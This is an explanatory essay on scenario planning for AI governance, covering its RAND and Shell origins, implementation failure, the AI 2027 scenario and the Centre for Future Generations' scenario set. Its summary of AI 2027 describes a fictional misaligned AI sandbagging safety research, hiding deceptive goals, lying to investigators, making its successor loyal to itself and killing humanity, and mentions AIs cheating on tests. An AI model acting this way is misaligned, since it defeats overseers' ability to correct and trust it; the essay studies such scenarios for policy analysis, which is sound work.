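# Scenario planning for advanced AI: how branching scenarios are built, and the objection that they neglect implementation failure

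## What scenarios are, and how they differ from forecasts and plans

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions when nobody can confidently predict what will happen. Practitioners describe one or more courses that events could take, in enough detail that a reader can examine each step, and then work out how a policy would fare in each. American military analysts developed the practice early in the Cold War, and the oil company Shell brought it into business planning around 1970. More recently it has spread to AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and agreements meant to keep advanced AI safe. One objection to its use there is that practitioners tend to assume a policy will work as written once it is adopted.

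### The basic terms

Suppose a government is considering a law on large training runs, the long computations that build AI models from data. A company would need a licence before starting any run that uses more than a set amount of computing power.

A forecast states what will happen, usually with a probability, such as a 30% chance that the legislature passes the bill by the end of next year. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) require that a forecasting question pass a "clairvoyance test": a clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will the law make AI safer?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "safer" means.

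A plan is a set of intended actions. An AI licensing plan, for example, would cover the compute threshold, the agency that issues licences, the agency's budget, what its inspectors check and what happens to a company that cheats. A plan includes other people's reactions only as hopes or assumptions.

A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, including how people and organizations react, in enough detail to examine step by step. For example, a law regulating AI training runs above a certain size passes in spring, and the agency enforcing it opens with twelve staff. In autumn, a company splits one large run into two smaller ones, each just under the threshold, and an inspector notices the electricity bill. The author has to think these events are possible but doesn't have to expect them.

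The inspector's report creates a branch point, an event or decision where a scenario splits into two or more continuations. The minister can prosecute the company or quietly let it apply late, and the author can write a continuation for each choice.

A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which people play the actors in a scenario and decide what each would do, so the author no longer makes that choice. If a former minister, a company lawyer and an engineer are given the inspector's report, they may well do something the author hadn't thought of.

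### Origins at RAND and Shell

Scenario planning began with nuclear strategy, a subject with no past cases to study. After the Second World War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up by the US Air Force, tried to work out a nuclear strategy by calculation. Scoblic and Tetlock recount that its first model produced a plan to overwhelm Soviet air defences with a fleet of ageing bombers carrying no bombs. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, preferred to tell short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile in strategy+business, Leo Rosten, a friend of Kahn's from the film world, suggested calling these stories "scenarios".

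In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) defined scenarios as attempts to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, and said explicitly that they are not predictive devices. He valued them because they make analysts work through details they could skip in abstract discussion, and because they show "branching points dependent upon critical choices". He thought they could also serve as artificial case histories where real ones were scarce.

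Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, took up Kahn's approach in the late 1960s. He faced two uncertainties in France, which were whether the government would liberalise the oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful. Two outcomes for each gave four futures, forming the two-axis grid that has since become the default in many fields. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual procedure. A group picks an issue, lists the forces that drive it, and links those forces into clusters of cause and effect. It gives each cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes, then ranks the clusters by uncertainty and impact. The top two become the axes, and the group describes each quadrant and writes a story for it.

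For the licensing law, one axis might run from training in a few giant data centres to training spread over thousands of small ones, and the other from cooperation among the leading AI powers to open rivalry. A licensing agency looks workable if there are few data centres and the powers cooperate, but nearly pointless if training is widely spread and they are rivals.

Wack found his first grid disappointing. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. It helped to separate what was uncertain from what he called predetermined, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. His team decided that a disruption in oil supply was predetermined in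 much the same way.

To persuade managers who expected steady growth, Shell's planners wrote out the future those managers were assuming and listed what it would require. They called this the "three-miracles" scenario. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Producing countries would have to deplete their one valuable resource at consumers' convenience. And because no spare capacity would remain, there would have to be no wars in the region, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand.

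They presented the full set in September 1972, with the disruption timed for 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Shell's reputation for foresight dates from this episode, the method's most famous success, though Wack reported that in the months after the presentations no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that senior support was not enough to establish the method at Shell, which also had to train people and redesign its whole planning system. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, is more sceptical of the success story. It presents the scenarios partly as a means of influence, which Shell also showed to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organisation.

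### Plausible, not probable

Many scenario planners hold that scenarios should be "plausible, not probable", as Ramirez, Lang and colleagues put it in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. They reason that people turn to scenarios under deep uncertainty, when nobody can judge probabilities soundly. A further objection to assigning probabilities is that one must first list every possible outcome, and the list will omit the surprises that matter most.

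Forecasters reject the rule, or at least consider it insufficient. Every event added to a story makes the whole story less likely, yet added detail often makes it more convincing. If a licensing scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the full sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. A reader who found every step reasonable may still think the ending likely. Scoblic and Tetlock also object that a set of futures that includes China's rise, its collapse and everything in between gives an official little to act on, because the official needs to know which future is more likely.

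It is also doubtful that people can keep plausibility and probability apart. Derbyshire and colleagues showed 264 people diagrams of the forces behind Covid deaths in England and British house prices, together with current figures, and asked for a high and a low future value. Some were asked for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "probable" ones. With a simple diagram of the housing market, the average gap between high and low was about £174,000 for "surprising", £100,000 for "plausible" and £66,000 for "probable". With a more complex diagram, the gaps for "plausible" and "probable" were nearly equal, at £83,000 and £85,000, while the gap for "surprising" rose to £213,000. For Covid deaths, the researchers found no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable". The participants were online volunteers, not planners, so a well-run workshop might do better.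 Still, the result counts against the claim that the word "plausible" by itself leads people to consider a wider range of futures. Kahn had partly seen the problem. He thought plausibility a great virtue in a scenario, but warned against keeping to the most plausible or conventional events, because real events are not limited to these.

Forecasting also has limits. Scoblic and Tetlock report that the best performers in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency scored 30% better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information, but that even the best forecasters come close to random guessing on events three to five years away. They recommend combining the two methods. Planners write long-range scenarios and agree in advance on signposts, observable events that would indicate which scenario is unfolding, and forecasters estimate the probability of each signpost. For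 the licensing law, a signpost might be whether any company trains a leading model across more than one country by a given date. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman have since turned the idea into a five-step procedure for RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which the changing probabilities feed back into the scenarios. This combination seems the most sensible approach, because although planners can write scenarios without probabilities, anyone who has to divide a budget between two scenarios is weighting them, even if only implicitly.

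### Why AI governance took up the method

People who work on AI policy are in something like Kahn's position. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning in the field, argues that the alternatives are weak. In a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI experts gave very different answers to the same questions, and their answers shifted with the phrasing. The usual way to improve on expert opinion is to start with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, but there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to calculate how often humanity comes through safely. The Forecasting Research Institute had experts and skilled forecasters debate existential risks for months, with incentives to persuade each other, but the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

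Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. This is weaker evidence than the missing base rate, because even better forecasters would have no past cases to draw on. The result comes from one old tournament, and the group also notes a different analysis that rated Metaculus's AI forecasts more highly, while agreeing that AI questions are unusually hard.

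Governments also have to decide whether to pass a licensing law while experts still disagree about whether very large training runs will produce dangerous systems. A government that waits for the answer will learn it from the runs themselves.

None of this shows that scenarios work. If experts cannot say what is likely, they must judge what is plausible from the same patchy knowledge. Convergence Analysis accepts a version of this point. It expects most strategies to succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone must then judge which group of scenarios is more likely. It therefore recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting, partly because they help identify which questions to forecast.

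### When a plan fails in the carrying out

Implementation failure occurs when a government or company adopts a policy, but something that happens between the decision and the result prevents it from doing what its designers intended. This could happen to the licensing law in at least six ways.

The agency may lack staff or tools. For instance, it may have the legal right to inspect data centres but employ nobody who can tell from a server log how much compute a run used. Firms may also evade the rule, as the company that split its training run did. A well-known real case is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars were revealed in 2015 to have software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Capture is harder to spot because the agency looks busy. For instance, its engineers may come from the companies it licenses and expect to go back, and those companies may draft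 the safety test, until eventually every applicant passes.

Delay alone can make a law fail, even if no one acts in bad faith. If a lawsuit holds up the rules for two years, companies may already have trained the models the legislature was worried about. Enforcement can also weaken gradually. Inspectors might visit every licensed site in the first year but accept a signed form by the fifth, though no one decided to relax the law. Finally, if the law depends on a neighbouring country applying the same threshold, a new government there can withdraw by giving written notice, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after thirty years.

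Implementation failure is different from two other ways a plan can fail. The plan can be badly designed. If dangerous systems turn out to need little compute, a compute threshold will miss them however diligent the inspectors are. A plan can also go unadopted, like a bill that dies in committee or the warnings that most of Shell's decision centres did not act on. A rough test is to imagine that the government passes the law and everyone does exactly what it requires. If the harm still occurs, the design is at fault. The distinction is less clear when the designers could have foreseen the problem, since a law that needs two hundred specialists in a country that has twenty is arguably badly designed too.

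A scenario can, by definition, include such failures. The Finnish food company Fazer, one of the cases that Ramirez and colleagues describe, built a climate scenario that let its managers explore how their own countermeasures might fail or prove insufficient. People in the field disagree about how often AI scenarios do the same, and about where to put their effort. Some would write one main storyline in great detail, perhaps with a few alternative endings. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, takes this approach, with a storyline that branches into two endings. Others would build a set of contrasting scenarios, from a grid or from the larger tables of combinations that morphological analysis produces, and look for policies that hold up in all of them. Still others would put the limited effort into how plans are carried out, using tools such as the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that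 its plan has failed and works out why.

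## The case for writing one detailed future, step by step

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to tell the future of AI as a single story. It came out in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence around the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that produced it. He and his colleagues think writing out a future step by step teaches the writer things that abstract argument doesn't. They also think it is a good way to test policies, because many proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a believable story in which they succeed.

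### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe writing *AI 2027* one period at a time. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, by asking what would happen next. Then they took that period as given, wrote the following one, and continued until the story ended. They scrapped the result and started over many times, until they had a draft they found plausible. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. The story ended in catastrophe, so they also wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises, which took several rounds as well.

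Checks on drafts of "AI 2027" included separate forecasts of computing power, the date at which AI would automate coding, the speed of progress after that, the goals AIs might acquire, and security at AI companies. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, supplied independent estimates for some of this work. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. Those trends are a much weaker guide from 2027 on, when AI speeds up AI research in the story. Its authors thought that year's progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. They considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, but their median estimates were later.

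The team also used tabletop exercises as a check. In the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalls that when the team reached the strangest months of 2027, they would stop writing, play several games, and look to the results for ideas. In one game, the players had their AIs design a lie detector that worked on humans. Leaders negotiating a treaty could then question each other's cabinets every day about cheating. The president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before that game. *AI 2027* mentions the idea in a footnote but doubts it would settle much between the two powers, because China wouldn't trust a detector designed by American AIs, and its own AIs might sabotage a Chinese one.

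Many people had a chance to object to the scenario before it was published, though the project's own pages give different counts of the exercises and reviewers. The scenario's front page lists about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team credits "more than a dozen" exercises, says it has run over 30 in total, and thanks hundreds of reviewers. The pages may date from different months.

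The team modelled politics in much less detail than chips. When the interviewer asked how they had modelled political events, Kokotajlo answered that they had asked people at Washington think tanks and in Congress what they expected, that nobody knew, and that the team had picked a best guess. An early draft had California pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The bill failed in real life, and the published story has no meaningful AI regulation. The team had a quantitative model of how many chips China would own, but nothing comparable for whether a legislature would pass a law or an agency would enforce it, which matters for anyone using the story to judge policies.

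### Where the story splits

The two endings share everything up to October 2027. By then China has stolen the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of an earlier OpenBrain model, and China's leading AI company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent 10%. OpenBrain does its research with 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals aren't the ones its developers tried to give it, and it intends to make its successor loyal to itself.

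OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect this but can't prove it. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internals keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is furious. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to help run OpenBrain.

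Kokotajlo and colleagues split the scenario at that committee's vote on Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company in the "race" ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending. Two members changing their votes would be enough to change the outcome.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government, and in mid-2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. The company then builds a series of more transparent models, and people stay in control, though control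 rests mostly with a small committee of executives and officials.

In both endings, the United States and China also make a treaty and enforce it by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. In the race ending, the treaty is a sham because the AIs that design Consensus-1 are serving their own interests. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is loyal and reports the real terms to the White House, while the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government. The public terms look much the same in both stories, but the results differ because of who carries them out.

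In *AI 2027*, policies do not always work as written. OpenBrain has promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British never see the models it keeps in-house. The US government tightens OpenBrain's security requirements too late to stop the Chinese theft. In the race ending, the company leaves most of the monitoring of Agent-5 to the long-outdated Agent-2, because nobody can justify paying more for a less capable system. Following events in order seems to have been enough to produce these cases of evasion, delay and decay.

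*AI 2027* makes more generous assumptions about the measures that the hopeful ending needs. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to effectively close five rival companies' AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A footnote explains that this is possible because the rivals' leaders cooperate, bringing no lawsuits and accepting token payments. An earlier footnote concedes that if the chief executives resisted, the result would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

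The authors would probably accept part of that. They wrote the slowdown by looking for the most likely route to human control from a bad starting point, and they state in an appendix that it is not a recommendation and that they disagree with many of the choices in both branches. They have also revisited some of its assumptions. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and the shutdown of Agent-4 is where the story departs from the slowdown ending.

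### An earlier blog post and a 75-minute version

Kokotajlo had used the same method four years earlier. In June 2021 he organised a two-day event for AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) planned for people to write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's, then revise and repeat. In one of his sample criticisms, a reader raises a question about implementation. The story has twenty nations promising each other not to build a certain kind of AI, and the reader asks the writer to say more about why and how they would do this.

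Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) one year at a time. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as though it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He argued that fiction writers usually start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, while real events run forwards and aren't arranged to make a point. He found the method hard because he had to invent a great deal and keep asking what would really happen. In several places he thought a step looked implausible but couldn't think of a better one, so he moved on.

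He thinks the effort gave him ideas he wouldn't otherwise have had. Once he had written a year in which everyone talked to chatbots, he had to consider how the chatbots would answer questions about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers and that users would then demand more personality. In the 2026 entry, he also mentions in passing that various countries have laws against AI-generated propaganda by then, but he doesn't explain why the laws are a patchwork or why the authorities often enforce them poorly.

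The 2021 post ends in 2026, although Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to some final outcome. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more readable, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, which limited what he could say in public. Kokotajlo left the company in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

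Members of the group have also made a version that anyone can try in an afternoon. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (Lifland and Griffin, 2024) describes the longer workshop it began as. Participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, then discussed and revised their drafts in groups of three. To guide the discussion, the organisers asked them to imagine that another person's scenario had come true up to some stage, and to say when they would then expect superintelligence. Nearly all of the 23 people who returned the feedback form called the workshop a good use of their time, and in general they got more out of the writing than the discussion. Eli Lifland, who went on to co-write *AI 2027*, thought the workshop was valuable mainly because it got people to do something they had already wanted to do.

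The shorter template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, allows 75 minutes. Participants spend 35 minutes on how someone builds the first AGI and 40 on what happens afterwards. The template defines AGI as an AI that is as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and faster and cheaper than human labour. The instructions are to give a best guess, to be specific even though specific guesses will be wrong, and not to entertain anyone or prove a point. Optional questions include who builds the first AGI, how far behind the others are, and whether anyone steals it.

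Kokotajlo especially likes having two people compare their scenarios. Because both have put dates on events, they can find the point where their stories diverge. The stories might match for three years, for example, before one describes an explosion of progress and the other a gradual economic change. The two people then know what they disagree about and roughly when they'll find out who was right.

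The template offers little help with policy, though. Its most direct question is whether there is "significant international coordination" and, if so, what the specifics are. A participant could write that the major powers sign a treaty in 2029, add a few clauses, and move on without considering whether anyone would keep it. Most people would probably do this, since they have 40 minutes for everything after AGI.

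### Writing a story to test a policy

*AI 2027* was meant as a forecast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project began work on a prescriptive scenario, showing roughly how it thought the US government should act, and explained why in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. *Scenario Scrutiny* proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. It describes this as a way to check and strengthen one plan, unlike scenario planning, which explores many possibilities.

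They list six kinds of weakness that a writer may find this way. The simplest is the "applause light", a proposal that consists mainly of values nobody objects to. For example, someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may discover, when they try to describe how it would work in practice, that they had no proposal beyond the word "democratic". They can then start making one.

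A bad analogy can go unnoticed in an essay for a long time. One example is the argument that governments should respond to AGI with retraining, because past technologies created new jobs for the workers they displaced. One suggested test is to write out the years after AI has automated all office work. The displaced workers might move into manual jobs, or jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to consider whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long it will be before the automated researchers work out robotics and the manual jobs go too. After a few such steps, the writer is likely to notice that AGI, unlike earlier technologies, can also do the jobs the workers are retraining for.

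Some proposals set a goal without considering its consequences. One example is "beat China" in the race to AGI, to which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies, "Then what?" Suppose the United States gets there first, and China starts an emergency programme that will catch up in a year. The United States could spend that year sabotaging Chinese data centres, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth. People who want to win the race often haven't said which they would choose.

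Other proposals address a real problem but not the main one. Suppose it is 2027, the AI company OpenBrain suspects that its model Agent-4 is misaligned, and its rival DeepCent is two months behind. Advocates of detailed scenarios can't see how making AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause would affect events at that point. Liability might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't help a company choose between losing control of its AI and losing its lead. They grant that a supporter of liability may be worried about a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, or may only be claiming to solve part of the problem. For partial measures, they suggest looking for a scenario in which the measure matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far the writer had to depart from their usual expectations to reach it.

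By the rough test from the previous section, these four weaknesses are faults in the plan itself. Retraining programmes, for example, would fail to replace the lost jobs even if officials ran them perfectly. The other two are closer to implementation failure. One is optimism, especially assuming that somebody will act against their own interests for no stated reason. A person who proposes an international safety agreement may forget that the signatories would otherwise be racing and are probably looking for a way out of the agreement. The other is inconsistency, where one part of the plan relies on something that another part, or the writer's own forecast, rules out.

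The authors recommend that writers look for all these by repeatedly asking "what happens next?" and also asking "is the world in equilibrium?" By equilibrium they mean that every actor has already taken all the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing and the constraints it faces. If the world isn't in equilibrium, at least one actor has an available move it would want to make, and the writer should consider including that move in the scenario. In the licensing example, splitting the training run is such a move, and a writer who asks about equilibrium will anticipate it.

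The paper makes fairly modest claims about what a successful story proves, comparing it to the blueprint and cost estimates that a construction firm submits with its bid. A blueprint alone is not enough reason to award the contract, but it is reasonable to refuse to consider a bid without one. The paper also lists drawbacks, including the risk that writers become too attached to the one future they have described.

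### The pause that needed missing technology

The best evidence that the method can uncover an implementation problem comes from the authors' own experience drafting the prescriptive scenario. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. The pause had to come before either country built a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, because after that point AI would start to speed up its own development.

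When the AI Futures Project team came to write the agreement, they saw that a robust one would be much harder to reach unless each country could check that the other had really stopped. Much of the technology for such checks didn't exist yet. So the team went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly in 2020. They report that this made the scenario more consistent and also changed their current policy priorities.

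An essay can recommend "a verified pause" without giving a date or describing the work that verification requires. The problem came up in a story because the pause there happens in a particular month, so the writer has to ask what tools the inspectors will use that month and who started building them. Answering that question turned a proposal for later diplomacy into a case for funding research now, which is a very useful result for a planning exercise. The group has kept the idea, and its July 2026 report recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

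Still, this is one case, reported by the method's advocates, who didn't compare it with any other method. An arms-control specialist with a checklist might have asked about verification right away, without writing a story.

The repair plan could also fail. A crash programme needs money from Congress, engineers who could earn more elsewhere, and test results that both countries believe, all before a deadline that depends on how fast AI companies work. The account of this episode doesn't cover what happens if the programme is a year late, although by the scenario's own standard that question should be asked.

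The same group had already written in *AI 2027* that the technology would not be enough even if it arrived on time. In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause in December 2027, but the talks fail even though both countries have been working on the technical means to enforce one. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "the main problem is not technical but political". Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the mechanisms can guarantee the other side's honesty, whatever its engineers think. The crash programme might help convince them that the mechanisms work, but it would not make either government more willing to be seen giving in.

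### Do governments follow their incentives?

Pride of that kind complicates the equilibrium question. A reader commenting on the post argued that the test is useless for a president like Donald Trump, citing tariffs, incoherent export controls and other decisions that seemed to come from ego or whim and served neither the national interest nor even a large interest group. The reader was sure that if China's leader insulted Trump about AI on national television, American policy would change massively, even though the two countries' incentives would stay basically the same. In this view, nobody should treat a nation as a rational actor unless it has a stable record of behaving like one.

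The AI Futures Project had partly anticipated this. In a footnote, it accepts that actors don't always act in their own best interests, because they may fail to coordinate, lack information or overlook an option. It asks writers who depart from equilibrium to make the reason explicit. In January 2028 of the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, the Chinese leadership orders DeepCent to adopt an untested safety method. *AI 2027* attributes this to wishful thinking and explains the pressure behind it. China can't slow down without falling further behind, and hundreds of experts are claiming to have a quick solution.

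The footnote is a reasonable but partial answer. If a plan depends on a government ignoring its interests, the writer has to say so, and readers can decide whether they believe it. But this works much better for ignorance or poor coordination, which usually leave some trace in advance, than for whim. A writer can include an angry president who abandons a treaty or leave him out, and both versions will satisfy the rule. The commenter's example may be most useful as a "what if?" question, which the paper also recommends. One of the paper's examples is what would happen if the head of an AI company secretly wanted to be a dictator. A similar question is whether the verification programme would survive a president who lost interest in it.

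The equilibrium question has a second limit, even when leaders are rational. It helps the author find evasion and withdrawal, because in those cases someone gains by undermining the policy. It helps less when everyone means well but the agency has only twelve staff. The definition of equilibrium allows for constraints, so the world may be in equilibrium while the law fails, because the agency is doing the best it can with twelve people. To write that failure into the story, the author must already know how many inspectors the job takes and how long it would take to hire them.

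## The case for a set of contrasting futures

A single scenario tests a law in only one future, even if it specifies how many inspectors the law needs. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that progress in 2027 could be much slower or faster than in their scenario, and a policy that suits their version of 2027 might be useless or harmful in another. Advocates of scenario sets conclude that if no single path is likely, a government should test its policy against several.

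The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published ten possible endings for the next years of AI, and three of them illustrate the argument best. In each, the US government restricts open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In "Decentralised mayhem", the US, the EU and China pass such a ban only after a research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful open model and criminals start using it for ransomware. The ban comes too late because nobody can recall the copies. In "Silicon blackmail", an American order removes most of the alternatives to five big American companies, and the ones still operating in Europe threaten to leave unless the EU weakens its rules. In "The agent economy", the EU responds to the American ban by requiring publicly funded models to be open, a European company builds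 a competitive system, and customers can still choose between suppliers.

A reader of only "Decentralised mayhem" would want the ban sooner, while a reader of only "Silicon blackmail" might not want it at all. A reader of all three would probably ask what else has to be in place before the ban is safe, a useful question that a writer working on one storyline could easily miss.

### How a set tests a policy

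Convergence Analysis builds scenarios from strategic parameters. These are uncertain features of the world, such as how soon transformative AI arrives or how hard it is to make safe, that affect which policies are necessary or workable. A scenario is one combination of values for these parameters. A threat model describes a route to catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon. A theory of victory describes a route to avoiding catastrophe, such as strong international regulation. The planner then asks whether a policy would block the threat or help bring about the victory in each scenario.

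For the licensing law, the theory of victory might be a world where a few inspected companies do all the large training runs. One parameter would be how much compute a dangerous model needs. If it needs little, this theory of victory fails and the planner needs a different one.

Convergence Analysis says a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. Sustainability matters because a 1% risk of catastrophe every year adds up to about a 63% risk over a century, so a good strategy should keep reducing the risk. This condition is the part of the scheme that comes closest to addressing implementation failure, because a licensing agency whose enforcement weakened over time would not meet it. But researchers have published much less on theories of victory than on threat models, so a planner will usually find success described less well than disaster.

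Planners also need to test parameters together, because parameters interact. Most people would rather have twenty years than five to prepare for AGI, and would rather safety be easy than hard. But if safety is easy, they might prefer AGI to arrive sooner, which a planner who looked only at timing would miss. The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Hua and Belfield studied whether EU competition law would stay enforceable as AI develops. Their variables gave 486 combinations, so they mostly examined one variable at a time. Convergence Analysis estimates that straightforward reasoning can handle at most about four to six parameters.

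Morphological analysis handles bigger tables. The planner lists the possible states of several factors, forms every combination, and discards the inconsistent ones. Kilian and colleagues began with 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations, then used an expert survey and a computer to find four clusters. As Convergence Analysis notes, those four scenarios have predictive value only if the experts' forecasts do. This dependence is a problem for a method that people adopted because they didn't trust forecasts.

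### From 25 factors to 512 combinations

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used a simpler, yes-or-no version for the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios in *Advanced AI*. They describe their method in enough detail for a reader to redo the arithmetic.

The team began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. To make the factors as independent of one another as possible, it dropped "upstream" ones, which matter mainly through their effect on something else, and "downstream" ones, which mainly result from something else. It dropped job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on what AI can do. This left nine factors.

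| Factor | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated research | AI can make AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | Someone knows a method that keeps an AI's goals in line with its developer's, even when humans can no longer judge its work |
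| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win an AI race |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework restricting advanced AI development |

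Nine factors with two values each give 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

### From 512 to 210, and then to ten

The team next removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It examined pairs and triplets of factors, because one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. The method page lists four exclusions.

| Combination removed | Reason | Left |
|---|---|---|
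| No automated research and no scalable alignment | Misalignment matters less if AI stays weaker | 384 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead and no safety agreement | These can't all hold while companies lead development | 336 |
| Open-weight models and no guardrails | Misuse is more relevant to policy | 252 |
| US–China rivalry and no automated research | Governments wouldn't race without rapid gains | 210 |

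The rivalry exclusion removes only 42 combinations because the alignment exclusion has already removed some of the same ones. Applying the four exclusions in a different order changes the intermediate numbers but not the total of 210.

The stated reason for the open-weight exclusion doesn't match its coding. The team wrote that it left out futures with powerful open models and *no* large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. But the printed code removes open-model futures with "no guardrails", where nothing reliably prevents misuse, and those are the futures the team wanted to keep. The mistake doesn't change the total, because either version removes a quarter of the combinations. "Decentralised mayhem", a story about open models and misuse, fits the team's explanation, but the code would exclude it.

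The definition of a narrow American lead is also inconsistent. It is less than a year in the table of factors but at least a year in the explanation of the exclusion. The table must be right, because an American company can't be a year ahead of everyone while being less than a year ahead of China.

The alignment exclusion is odder because, taken literally, it leaves no place among the remaining 210 combinations for "Plateau", one of the five main published scenarios. If alignment hardly matters when progress is slow, it would make sense to treat solved and unsolved alignment as one case. The exclusion instead deletes the unsolved case, so the only slow futures left are those in which researchers have solved alignment. In "Plateau", progress is slow, but nobody has announced a method for solving alignment, and AI systems still cheat on the automated tests that grade them.

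These are probably slips in the write-up, and outsiders can find them only because the group published its rules. Still, they suggest that the grid influenced the final set less than the arithmetic implies. The larger reduction came afterwards, when the team discussed the remaining 210 combinations and grouped them into ten storylines, an average of 21 combinations each. It asked which futures were "must-haves", and whether changing a factor within a cluster would change what a policymaker ought to do. Another team could reasonably reach a different ten from the same 210, and the Centre for Future Generations doesn't claim that its method is universally replicable.

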